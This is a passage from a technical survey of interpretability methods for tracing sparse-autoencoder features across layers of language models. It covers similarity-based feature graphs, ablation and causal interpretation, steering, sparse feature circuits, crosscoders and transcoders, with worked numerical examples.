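At layer 17, the older feature accounts for 23% of the squared length and the MLP feature for 62%, which fits the team's view that the MLP added theoretical content to an existing feature. At layer 7, the older feature accounts for only 9%, so layer 7 is the best candidate for where the feature emerges, with the MLP as its main source. Some features below layer 7 also concern physics, but their link to the layer 7 feature is weak.

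The source at layer 7, feature 7/mlp/6110, has a label about datasets and classification, but its direction is close to that of a particle physics feature. The label may be too narrow, or the two features may have similar directions but respond to different text. Comparing the passages that activate them would help to settle this.

Laptev and colleagues also describe a shift after layer 17 from measurement towards theory, and they consider the MLP features at layers 20 to 24 more theoretical than the residual ones. The labels support this only in part. The MLP feature at layer 21 has a label about data or performance metrics, and the residual labels at layers 19 and 25 refer to measurements again. Differences this small could come from the wording of the labels.

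The method keeps only the best residual match at each step, so the drawing can't show a fork in the residual stream, even if one feature has several close successors. It also always finds a match, so no residual feature is isolated. Merges with MLP features depend on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.80 instead of 0.25, the gauge theory feature would disappear and layer 17 would look like an ordinary link in a chain.

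The published list also contains no attention features, only residual and MLP ones, and the team had no labels for its attention dictionaries. A reader therefore can't tell from the list whether attention helped create the feature at layer 7.

The team's second example is 12/res/14455, a feature for mentions of London. Other researchers had found that strongly raising this feature made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. The feature's flow graph has fashion features in the earlier layers, which Laptev and colleagues take as a sign that the London feature inherited their meaning. The team already knew about the fashion text when it interpreted the graph, so a better test would be to use flow graphs to predict the side effects of steering with other features before trying it.

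### Finding wrong labels

Near-identical features should have matching labels. Balcells and colleagues found the three wrong labels mentioned in the first section by reading the text that activated pairs whose labels disagreed. In each of these pairs, the upstream label was the wrong one:

| Text detected | Upstream feature | Downstream feature and its label | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pad" and "pads" | 0/60 | 1/7834, objects with flat surfaces, used for purposes such as writing or gaming | 0.991 |
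| "ria" | 0/134 | 1/24445, the term "ria" | 0.992 |
| "aur" | 3/7661 | 4/19195, the word "aur" | 0.998 |

Other pairs are worth checking based on the same comparison. Features 4/23820 and 5/22527 have a Jaccard similarity of 0.982, but one label is about questions or debates and the other is about doubt or uncertainty. Both features might respond to a word such as "whether". The team didn't report how many close pairs have conflicting labels, so we can't tell from the three examples how common such errors are.

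Comparing the upstream and downstream labels reveals a mistake only when the labels disagree, so matching labels can still be wrong. For "ria" and "aur", the downstream label named the correct text. For "pad", the upstream label was about cushioning and the downstream one about flat surfaces, so GPT-3.5 seems to have guessed two different meanings of the word. If it had written "cushioning" both times, the error would have gone unnoticed. Near-identical features are especially likely to share a mistake because the labelling model sees almost the same examples for both.

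A label from another model helps, but it isn't fully independent. For feature 10/8381, Neuronpedia lists one label by GPT-3.5 and another by GPT-4o mini, and both labels mention graphs. The two models used the same labelling method, so unrepresentative examples could skew both labels.

It is safer to test a label against the feature's activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a language model to predict from a label how strongly a feature would fire on each token. For residual-stream features in Llama 3.1 8B, they compared each feature's own label with one copied from the most similar feature in their training set:

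| Label | Correlation between predicted and real activations | Similarity to the feature's own label |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.433 | 100 |
| Copied from the nearest feature | 0.337 | 58.5 |

The copied labels kept about 78% of the predictive correlation. These neighbours were only the closest available, so labels copied between features with a correlation of 0.99 would probably do better. Even the features' own labels predicted activations only moderately well, so two matching labels can both be poor descriptions.

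*SAGE* (2025) also criticises labels that a model writes in a single pass without testing. Its system proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them on the SAE and revises them. This could catch a labelling mistake shared by two neighbouring features, and it is better suited to features that respond to several unrelated patterns.

Label quality can also vary with depth, which makes a change of labels along a chain harder to interpret. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested its own labels at five depths of Gemma 2 9B. At 70% and 90% of the way through the model, the score for identifying what activates a feature stayed above 80%, but the score for describing the feature's effect on the output kept falling and was lowest at the 90% depth. Matching labels near the end of a chain are therefore better evidence that two features respond to the same text than that they have the same effect on the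 output.

### Other maps of features

Most other visual tools show the structure within one layer. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that draws "ball mapper" graphs. The tool covers a layer's feature vectors with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node, and joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. A path through such a graph links neighbouring groups of features in one layer, whereas a chain in a feature graph follows a concept from layer to layer.

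Users compare the drawings for different layers to study changes with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, features for food and electronic devices are mixed at layer 0 and more clearly separated at layer 25. However, the tool chooses features by comparing their labels with a list of concepts, so some of the apparent separation could come from better labels at layer 25. The drawings also don't show which features at layer 0 correspond to which features at layer 25.

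The team also found that UMAP, a common method for placing features on a flat map, distorted the distance between two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space. The maps in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) let users zoom from broad groups of features to individual ones, but they don't link layers either.

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) draws a separate graph for each feature. Its nodes are the tokens that often appear near the feature's strong activations, and its edges join tokens that appear together. The paper uses only Bloom's layer-6 dictionary for GPT-2 small and doesn't compare layers. These graphs don't depend on decoder directions, so researchers could compare them across layers even if a concept's direction changed between them. But the similarity measure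 uses how often tokens appear together and ignores which tokens they are. It could match two features for different programming languages because their text has a similar structure, so researchers would need to check the tokens separately before using the measure to link features in a feature graph.

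## Whether a link is causal

Two features linked by an edge in a feature graph fire on the same tokens, so the one in the earlier layer seems to cause the later one to fire. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features could fire through unrelated mechanisms, but they consider it more plausible that the upstream feature drives the downstream one.

The order of the layers supports part of this reading. The downstream feature can't be the cause, because a later layer can't affect an earlier one within a single run of the model. But the edge doesn't show what would happen without the upstream feature. Balcells and colleagues pose the causal question as a counterfactual, asking how much the downstream feature would change, on inputs where both features fire, if the upstream one were zero and everything else stayed the same.

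*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this definition of a cause to the philosopher David Hume in 1748 and credits David Lewis with formalising it in 1973. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers often take the definition for granted. It works better than correlation, but it misses some causes in predictable ways.

### Four ways to misread an edge

Two features can be correlated because they share an earlier cause, even if neither affects the other. Suppose the token "China" adds 5 units of direction (1, 0) and 5 units of direction (0, 1) to the state before either dictionary reads it. The upstream feature detects the first direction and the downstream feature detects the second. Both fire at strength 5 on every "China", so their correlation is 1. Removing the upstream feature changes the state from (5, 5) to (0, 5), and the downstream feature still fires at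 5.

**Redundant siblings.** Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and either rock would have broken it. If only one rock were taken away, the bottle would still break, so neither seems to be a cause. The same could happen in a model if an MLP wrote 5 units of some direction whenever at least one of two upstream features was active. When both are active, removing just one would change nothing, but removing both would remove all 5 units.

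Mueller also suggests testing the opposite intervention, activating a feature on text where it is normally inactive. In the MLP example, activating either sibling alone would produce the 5 units and reveal its role. The problem may be less common than the example suggests. According to Mueller, nobody had yet found a group of components in a large language model that were redundant in this strict sense. The effects of components usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference.

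**Compensation.** Sometimes a second mechanism takes over only when the first fails. Mueller's examples include backup attention heads, which start to matter when researchers remove another head. Ablating the main part then underestimates what it normally does, and ablating the backup shows no effect unless the main part is already gone. This is probably less of a problem for an edge between adjacent layers than for an effect on the model's final output, because only one layer can compensate.

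A link between features can be causal even when no module computes anything from the upstream feature. The residual stream copies each direction forward, so removing a direction at one layer also removes it at the next. In the running example, the upstream feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5.0, and the state is (3.0, 4.0). Removing the feature leaves (0, 0). If the modules still add (0.1, −0.1), the downstream encoder computes −0.02 instead of 4.98, and the downstream feature switches off.

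Ablation can therefore miss a link that involves computation and confirm one that doesn't. This matters for both main experiments on feature graphs.

### The ablation test on GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues tested whether pairs with higher similarity scores also have larger causal effects. For each pair, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran a batch of text through the model and recorded the activations of the features at layer k + 1.
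2. They encoded and decoded the state at layer k and stored the reconstruction error, ε = x − x̂.
3. They ran the same batch again, encoded the state at layer k and set the upstream feature to zero.
4. They decoded the remaining features and added the stored error back.
5. They passed this modified state on and recorded the activations at layer k + 1 again.
6. They calculated the mean change in the downstream feature's activation and took its absolute value.

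Step 4 prevents the SAE's own inaccuracy from affecting the result. If the upstream feature i has activation f_i and decoder direction d_i, the modified state is

x′ = (x̂ − f_i d_i) + ε = x − f_i d_i

The state differs from the original only by the feature's own contribution. Without the error term, it would also lose everything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Leaving out the SAE's error can be misleading, as the first section's example shows. The state was (3.1, 3.9), and the SAE reconstructed it with one feature in direction (0.6, 0.8), leaving an error of (0.112, −0.084). Suppose the next layer changes nothing and a downstream feature has encoder direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the upstream feature. Its activation is 0.14. If the team removes the upstream feature and adds the error back, the activation is still 0.14. If the team leaves the error out, the activation falls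 to zero, and the upstream feature seems to have an effect it doesn't have.

The team could ablate only one feature at a time, because removing two together might create interference. They therefore divided each similarity measure into ten equal ranges, such as Pearson correlations from 0.1 to 0.2, and drew ten random feature pairs from each range for each pair of adjacent layers. This gave 110 feature pairs per range and 1,100 per measure, out of about 6.6 billion possible edges.

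The mean effect rose with similarity for all four measures, and Jaccard had the weakest relationship. Balcells and colleagues call the measures "at least weak indicators" of causal effect. They conclude that their graph often identifies causal relationships but that readers should treat it mainly as correlational.

Jaccard may do worst because it gives a low score to a pair in which a narrow feature falls inside a broader one, as in the earlier worked example. If the broad feature drives the narrow one, the pair would have a large causal effect but a low Jaccard score, which would weaken the trend.

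The rising average doesn't show what share of edges are causal, because a few pairs with large effects can raise the mean of a whole range. The test also measures raw changes in activation, so a feature that usually fires at strength 40 can lose ten times as much as one that fires at 4 when both switch off completely. Taking the absolute value hides whether the upstream feature supported the downstream one or suppressed it.

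The residual connection alone could produce the trend, because most pairs in the top Pearson range are pass-through features. These would show large effects even if the layer between them did nothing. The decoder-to-encoder product described earlier can be used to check this, since it predicts the change that the residual connection would cause by itself. If the measured change in the downstream pre-activation is about the same, the feature has passed through the layer. A large difference would mean that the attention or MLP module responded to the upstream feature's removal.

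The same caution applies to the gate-like groups. In the earlier example of an AND that came from the later SAE's threshold, removing either input would switch the downstream feature off, as it should with a true AND, even though the layer in the example changes nothing.

### Deactivating the nearest match

Laptev and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature's supposed source and checked whether the feature stayed active. They chose five random tokens from each of 35 web texts. On each token they sampled up to 25 active features at each of layers 6, 12 and 18, for a total of 13,106.

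For each target feature, they took its active matches in the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. They removed each match from the corresponding vector, on that token only, using

h ← h + (r − 1) a d

Here h is the vector, a is the match's activation, d is its decoder direction and r is a rescaling coefficient. Setting r to 0 subtracts the match's whole contribution. As in the GPT-2 test, the reconstruction error stays in place.

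The team compared four ways of choosing the match: the nearest feature by decoder cosine, the partner in a one-to-one permutation, all five nearest features, and one of those five at random. They reported two results for each method. The success rate is the number of targets that switched off, divided by the number that had an active match. The activation change is

1 − (new activation / old activation)

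A target whose activation falls from 5 to 2 has an activation change of 0.6, but it doesn't count as a success because it is still active.

The random choice had a much lower success rate than the nearest match. Laptev and colleagues take this to confirm that the nearest match carries causal information. Using all five matches made little difference for features whose only active match was in the MLP or attention output. It mattered mainly when a residual match combined with a match in a module, which suggests that the nearest match alone misses some causes.

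The results also varied with the source group:

| Active matches of the target | What happened |
|---|---|
| One | Removing it reduced the target's activation more than removing one of several matches did |
| Residual and MLP, or residual and attention | Removing the residual match switched off the module match about as often as it switched off the target |
| Several of any kind | In most cases, the target switched off only after the team removed all of them |

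Targets that lost all their active matches were often as likely to stay active ("from nowhere") as to switch off. The method must therefore miss other causes, such as information that attention brings from other tokens.

Much of the advantage of the nearest match over a random one could come from geometry. Suppose a target has an activation of 5 and a threshold of 2, and its encoder and decoder directions are the same. A match with a cosine of 0.9 and an activation of 5 contributes 4.5, so removing it leaves 0.5 and the target switches off. A match with a cosine of 0.3 and the same activation contributes 1.5, so removing it leaves 3.5 and the target stays on. The nearest match has the larger effect because its direction contains more of the target's direction, even if no module responds to the removal.

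For a match in the MLP output, this result still shows that the MLP supplied some of the target's activation, because the removed part was something the MLP added at that layer. It doesn't show which earlier features the MLP used.

The second row of the table is better evidence of computation. The residual stream doesn't copy a feature into the MLP output, so if removing a residual feature switches off an MLP feature, the MLP must have been using something in the residual feature's direction. A follow-up could record this effect for each pair of residual and MLP features, not only whether the final target switches off.

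One result suggests some noise in these classifications. After removing an MLP match, Laptev and colleagues occasionally found a new active match in the attention output. Attention runs before the MLP in each layer, so removing an MLP feature shouldn't affect it. They found this unexpected and attribute it to sporadic behaviour in the model.

Redundancy affects the two measures differently. If two siblings each contribute 3 to a target with a threshold of 2, removing one lowers the target from 6 to 3. The target is still above its threshold, so the removal does not count as a success, but the activation change is 0.5. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence against a link, especially for targets with several sources.

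The team also varied r. Between complete removal and no change, the target's activation didn't change in proportion to r, and they take this as a sign that other paths still supplied information. Reducing the matches had the strongest effect on targets with only a residual source. Boosting them had more effect on targets that combined a residual source with a module.

### From single links to a path

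A flow graph joins many one-step links into a path, but the first feature on the path may not cause the last, even if each link is causal. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

The same can happen with features. Suppose feature A adds 4 to feature B, and B adds 4 to feature C. A also makes an attention head subtract 4 from C. If C's activation would be 5 without these effects, it stays at 5 with them, because the two effects on C cancel. Removing B alone lowers C to 1, and removing A lowers B by 4, so both links pass an ablation test. But removing A also stops the attention head from suppressing C, so C stays at 5.

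Mueller gives conditions that would make the inference safe. Under one set, A can produce every possible value of B, and every causal path from A to C goes through B. The whole residual stream between two layers might be such a bottleneck, but a single feature seldom is, because the stream contains many other features. Mueller therefore recommends treating each edge as purely local by default, and assuming nothing about two features without a direct edge unless the features between them form a bottleneck or the first feature can determine their values.

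Laptev and colleagues call their method a "causal, cross-layer interpretability framework" in the abstract of the published version of their paper. The deactivation test supports this description for some single steps at three layers. It doesn't establish that 7/res/16335, which may be where the particle physics concept emerges, causes 24/res/14548 seventeen layers later. A direct test would remove the layer-7 feature and measure the layer-24 feature on the same tokens. A chain of features is most likely to pass this test if the residual stream merely carries them, since nothing along the way needs to recompute the concept.

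### Steering along a flow graph

Laptev and colleagues also tested whether flow graphs help to control what the model writes. For their main experiment, they tried to suppress a theme they call "Scientific concepts and entities". They started from ten residual features, chosen with the help of Neuronpedia's labels:

| Layer | Features and their topics |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9811, gravity |
| 18 | 14053, theoretical frameworks; 1336, dark matter and astronomy |
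| 20 | 4506, physical laws |
| 21 | 13226, quantum theories |
| 22 | 9002, models and their specifications; 15105, force and energy |
| 23 | 4086, forces in physical systems |
| 24 | 7017, electromagnetism; 14548, particle physics |

They built a flow graph from each feature and kept the graphs whose labels stayed relevant to the theme. They then compared three interventions. The baseline suppressed only the original ten features. The single-layer method suppressed the graphs' features at one chosen layer, and the cumulative method suppressed those at every layer from 0 up to the chosen one.

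The model continued a sentence about the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics, writing up to 96 tokens. GPT-4o mini rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of the theme. With both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score was

(1 − topic presence) × coherence

A text that scores 1 out of 5 for the theme and 4 out of 5 for coherence gets (1 − 1/5) × 4/5 = 0.64. Because the two parts are multiplied, a method that removes physics by making the model write nonsense gets a low score. But a perfectly clear text that is still 40% on topic gets the same score, 0.6, as an off-topic text with a coherence of 0.6.

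The cumulative method beat the single-layer method, and suppressing the features from the flow graphs along with the original ten beat suppressing the ten alone. The results also depended less on the strength of the intervention. With larger rescaling coefficients, the best layer for the single-layer method moved towards the start of the model. Laptev and colleagues suggest that several small changes disturb the state less than one large change, and that early removal allows later layers to recover general linguistic information.

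The comparison does not show what caused the improvement. Nine of the original ten features are in layers 18 to 24, while the cumulative method can act on every layer and many more features. Any large set of physics features spread over the same layers might have worked just as well. The experiment also used only one prompt, which already mentions theoretical physics.

### When amplification makes text worse

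The team amplified four themes from other researchers' work: anger, mental health, weddings and religion. Each started from one feature at layer 12. The prompt was "I think", and the model added up to 36 tokens. The cumulative method usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent.

The residual stream offers a likely explanation. When researchers add a direction at one layer, the stream carries it to the next, where they add a similar direction again. Ten additions of strength s in the same direction produce a total of about 10s if no module removes them. Laptev and colleagues reduced the strength with depth, and one of their formulas was

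s′ = s × e^(αl), with α = −0.05

where l is the layer. This helps only a little, because ten additions at layers 0 to 9 would still add up to about 8s. Suppression limits itself, since the amount removed depends on the feature's current activation. Once one layer has removed a direction, the next has little left to remove.

The best layer for steering can differ from the layer where the original feature was found. In a smaller experiment on the research methodology theme, steering worked best at layer 5, although the ten starting features were all in layers 12 to 25. This is more useful evidence for flow graphs than the suppression scores, because the links led to effective features at a layer where the team had no starting features. The team warns that it hadn't tuned the settings properly, so the result could change.

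Successful steering shows that the chosen directions can together change the topic of the text, but not that any edge between them is correct. If half the edges in a graph were wrong but every feature still concerned physics, suppressing the whole set could still remove physics from the output. The modules that Deng and colleagues built from single prompts have the same limitation. To test the edges, researchers would need to compare a flow graph with an equally large set of features chosen from the same layers by label alone. To test one edge, they would need to change its upstream feature and measure the effect on its downstream feature rather than on the text.

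### Circuits for one task

Researchers can start with something the model does, rather than with similarity, and look for the features that cause it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) does this with Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. A sparse feature circuit is a graph of the features that affect one task, and each edge is an estimate of how much of the effect passes from one feature to another. Balcells and colleagues based their treatment of the reconstruction error on this work.

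One task is subject-verb agreement. The team compares "The teacher" with "The teachers" and uses a metric m that measures how much the model prefers "are" to "is":

m = log P(are) − log P(is)

The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m when the team runs the first prompt but gives the feature the activation it has on the second:

IE = m(first prompt, with a set to a_second) − m(first prompt)

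Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for each feature. Pythia-70M has 19 dictionaries of 32,768 features in this study, or about 620,000 possible features for each token, although most are inactive. The team therefore estimates the effects from gradients. A gradient shows how fast m changes when an activation changes slightly, so

estimated IE = gradient of m × (a_second − a_first)

Two forward passes supply the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every feature at once.

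The estimate can be wrong when the effect isn't linear. Suppose a feature increases m by 1 for each unit of activation up to 2, and has no further effect above that. Its activation is 5 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Changing the activation from 5 to 0 lowers m by 2, but the gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

Marks and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between the two activations. In the example, the points are 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 4.5. The gradient is 1 at the four points below 2 and zero at the rest (counting the gradient at exactly 2 as zero), so the average is 0.4. Multiplying by −5 gives −2, which is correct. This method takes more compute because the team can't process a feature and another that depends on it in the same pass. On 30 test inputs, the simple estimate was generally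 good but sometimes too low, especially in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were considerably more accurate.

### What the edges of a circuit measure

An edge in a sparse feature circuit combines two gradients. If removing an upstream feature lowers its activation by 5, each unit of it raises a downstream feature by 0.8, and each unit of the downstream feature raises m by 0.3, the edge has an effect of

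0.3 × 0.8 × (−5) = −1.2

The edge therefore depends on the task as well as the two features. The same pair would have an edge of zero for a metric that the downstream feature didn't affect.

The method also separates what the residual stream carries forward from what the attention and MLP modules compute. For two residual features in adjacent layers, the team calculates the total influence of the first on the second and subtracts the part that passes through the modules. If a one-unit increase in the upstream feature raises the downstream feature by 1.1 in total, and 0.3 of this comes through the MLP, the residual-to-residual edge has a weight of 0.8. The other 0.3 appears on edges into and out of the MLP. An ablation like the one on GPT-2 small would measure only the combined effect.

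Marks and colleagues also include reconstruction errors as nodes, so their circuits at least show that a causal path through the error exists, which a feature graph cannot represent. Such paths matter in Pythia-70M, where removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model.

To check a circuit, the team sets everything outside it to its average value and calculates

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

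A score of 1 means the circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on the task, compared with a model in which everything is set to its average. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the comparison with neurons, as its title indicates. The team measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards because the earliest features often respond to specific words that don't recur in the test data.

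Circuits simple enough to read can leave out much of the model's computation. The team labelled all 86 nodes in a circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the clause that separates it from the verb, and later ones promote a matching verb form. This is a plausible procedure for choosing the verb, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21.

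Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to correct a classifier. They trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession and removed them. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. These changes are strong evidence that the selected features affected the classifier. Like steering, the experiment doesn't test the edges, because the team chose and removed the features one by one.

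### Broad coverage or stronger edges

A circuit that includes only features with an effect on the output can miss how those features arise. Marks and colleagues' circuit for continuing numbered lists has an attention feature at layer 3 that promotes the next number but has no incoming edges. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's output. The new circuit linked detectors for particular numbers at layer 0 to features for lists of numbers at layer 1, and then to features for increasing sequences at layer 2.

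Like a flow graph, this circuit shows where a feature came from, but it links features by estimated causal effect instead of by how similar their directions are. It also includes features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the chosen texts more than the general mechanism. Mueller recommends using varied data and testing the circuit on separate datasets, because including every local influence would make the graph too large to read.

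A feature graph like Balcells and colleagues' can be built without a task, a metric or pairs of prompts. One pass over a large body of text produces scores for every pair of features in adjacent layers, including features that researchers would not find using any existing task. Marks and colleagues automated the choice of tasks and produced thousands of circuits, but each circuit describes the behaviour found in one group of texts. Attribution graphs are even narrower because each covers a single prompt.

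Testing every edge by ablation would take far more compute than calculating correlations. Balcells and colleagues' 10 million tokens make about 2,440 batches, and repeating them for each of the 270,336 features in the first 11 layers would take about 660 million batch runs. Restricting each test to text where the feature fires would avoid much of this compute, but ablation would still need far more than correlations do.

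Researchers can combine the two approaches. For example, the feature graph suggests that the general "evidence" feature 2/24349 leads to the court-evidence feature 4/8314. Researchers could collect texts on which 4/8314 fires, use its activation as the metric, and estimate the effect of every layer-2 feature. They could then ablate the strongest candidates, separately and together, to test whether 2/24349 is among the causes.

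## Features and links learned across layers

A similarity graph joins separately trained dictionaries, so some of the mismatch between two layers comes from how the dictionaries were trained and not from the model. Several newer methods avoid this problem. Some train one set of features for many layers, so a concept that persists across layers needs no link. Others calculate links from the model's weights on a particular prompt, or train each layer's features to predict those of the next.

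### One dictionary for every layer

The simplest approach is to train a single SAE on the residual stream at all layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, do this with an ordinary TopK SAE. They treat a token's states after layers 3 and 4 as two separate training examples, and minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x) + (1/32) × auxiliary loss

Dividing by the variance stops the layers with the longest vectors from dominating. The auxiliary loss trains features that have stopped firing to reconstruct what the active ones missed, which brings some of the inactive features back into use. The SAE has no edges, and a concept persists if the same feature fires at several layers.

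Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they calculated the share of a feature's activation that came from each layer and used these shares as weights to compute the variance of the layer number. Suppose a feature fires at strength 5 on two tokens, only at layer 2 on the first and only at layer 8 on the second. The variance is 0 on each token but 9 over both tokens together. A feature that fires equally at layers 4, 5 and 6 on every token has a variance of 2/3, both on a single token and over many.

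Real features were much closer to the first case. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for a single feature was 54–88% of the total variance across all features, so most features were active at a wide range of layers. On a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the feature's overall variance. A feature therefore tends to fire at one layer or a few neighboring layers on any given token, and these layers vary from token to token.

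This seems to conflict with the "panic" chain in GPT-2 small, where near-identical features fire on the same tokens at six layers. But a multi-layer SAE uses the same direction for a feature at every layer, so it needs a new feature whenever a concept changes direction. A feature can also drop out because the SAE keeps only the 32 largest activations at each layer. Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's state into coordinates closer to those of the last layer, to test the effect of these direction changes. The maps made features last somewhat longer on single tokens, but the overall pattern remained, so the changes they can correct explain only part of the pattern.

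A shared dictionary may also describe each layer less accurately. In GPT-2 small, replacing a layer's state with the shared dictionary's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.76 on average, compared with at most about 0.27 for Bloom's separate dictionaries. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different text and different numbers of active features. On three Pythia models, however, Lawson and colleagues found that the shared SAE performed about as well as single-layer SAEs they had trained themselves.

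Other methods with one dictionary encode only one layer per token. RouteSAE learns which layer to choose, while *ScopeSAE* uses gradients to estimate which layer's state most affects the prediction and picks that layer. These methods are better suited to collecting features than to following them across layers, because they give no activations for the layers they don't choose.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder gives each feature one activation per token and a separate decoder direction for every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it as

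Encode: f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l x^l + b_enc)

Decode: x̂^l = W_dec^l f + b_dec^l

where x^l is the state at layer l. The encoder adds up evidence from all layers, and the decoder uses the resulting activations to reconstruct every layer. A multi-layer SAE identifies a feature by its direction, whereas a crosscoder identifies it by the tokens on which it fires. The two approaches differ in the same way as decoder cosine and Pearson correlation do in a feature graph.

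The training loss is

L = Σ_l ‖x^l − x̂^l‖² + Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_i^l‖

where d_i^l is feature i's decoder vector at layer l. A feature with an activation of 2 and a decoder length of 0.6 at each of five layers adds 2 × 5 × 0.6 = 6 to the penalty. Five separate SAE features with the same activation and lengths would also add 6. Sharing a feature therefore doesn't lower the penalty, but it uses one dictionary entry instead of five. The length of the decoder vector at a layer shows how strongly the feature is present there, which replaces the chain of edges in a similarity graph.

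Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so there was a lot of repetition between layers for it to exploit. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

Most of its features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were more similar between layers than chance would predict, but drifted substantially even where the feature stayed strong. This is evidence against using cosine similarity between decoder vectors to follow a concept across many layers.

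A smaller experiment suggests one reason for the drift. The team trained a crosscoder that read the state before an MLP and reconstructed both that state and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: present only before the MLP, present only in its output, or present in both. Features in the last group often had quite different directions before the MLP and in its output, so the MLP seems to write many concepts it receives in a new direction. A nearest-neighbour search could easily count such a feature as newly created.

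The features present only in the output were often more general than their inputs. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while each of its strongest inputs responded to a particular word in a particular context. This is the reverse of the specialisation that Balcells and colleagues found for "special".

Lindsey and colleagues note that clustering SAE features by their activations might achieve the same consolidation, but that random variation in SAE training makes this difficult. A crosscoder does the clustering during training. One crosscoder feature can replace a chain of near-identical features, the simplest kind of community in GPT-2 small, but not a community such as the one for C++, whose members respond to different text. Lindsey's team presented all these results as preliminary.

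### Do crosscoder features really span layers?

Decoder lengths can exaggerate how many layers a feature uses. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They zeroed one layer's input at a time and measured the average relative change S_l in each feature's activation. Their functional coherence score is

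c = Σ_l S_l / max_l S_l

The score ranges from 1, when a feature depends on a single layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all of them. If zeroing one layer changes the activation by 80% and zeroing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, the score is 1.5 / 0.8 = 1.9. Standard crosscoder features averaged about 2, while the same formula applied to decoder lengths gave more than 7.

Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders mostly fail to find cross-layer features. However, the score measures which layers the encoder reads from, and the concept may be present at other layers too. If the states at neighbouring layers are very similar, the encoder can read a concept from one layer and the decoder can still correctly write it to all eight layers.

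Their own version, the fmxcoder, changes the crosscoder in two ways. It builds the encoder and decoder weights from three smaller tables of numbers, so the vectors for different layers are no longer independent. For position j in the state, feature i and layer l, the weight is

E(j, i, l) = Tr(G₁[j] G₂[i] G₃[l])

where each G is a small matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal of their product. Training also zeroes each layer's input at random, with a probability of 5% in the main version, but still requires the fmxcoder to reconstruct the original states:

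L = average over layers of ‖x^l − x̂^l(masked input)‖²

A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favours features that read several.

On Pythia-410M, the combination roughly doubled functional coherence, while the shared weights alone had little effect. GPT-4o mini classified 3,319 of the 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B as representing a concept, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. A feature for US states and cities was among those that depended on the most layers, while detectors for digits and closing brackets depended on only one layer.

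Depending on more layers didn't make the features better for classifying text, though. They were tested on six tasks, such as identifying a text's topic or programming language. In Gemma, the average F1 score was 51.2% for the standard crosscoder, 81.9% with shared weights alone and 73.0% with both shared weights and masking. Shared weights alone also scored higher than the combination in the other three models. Most of the practical gain therefore seems to come from the shared weights, although each result comes from a single training run.

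### Transcoders

Shared features show where a concept is present, but they don't explain how the model computes one concept from another. A transcoder is better suited to this question because it imitates a computation instead of describing a state. It reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y from a few active features, with the loss

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

The decoder-to-encoder product is more informative for transcoder features than for SAE features. Between two SAE features, it leaves out whatever the MLP does in response to the first. A transcoder feature represents part of an MLP's computation, and the product measures how much that feature's output contributes to a second transcoder feature through the residual connection.

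Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend this to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)

ŷ^l = Σ_{k≤l} W_dec^{k→l} a^k

The training loss is

L = Σ_l ‖ŷ^l − y^l‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i^l‖ a_i^l)

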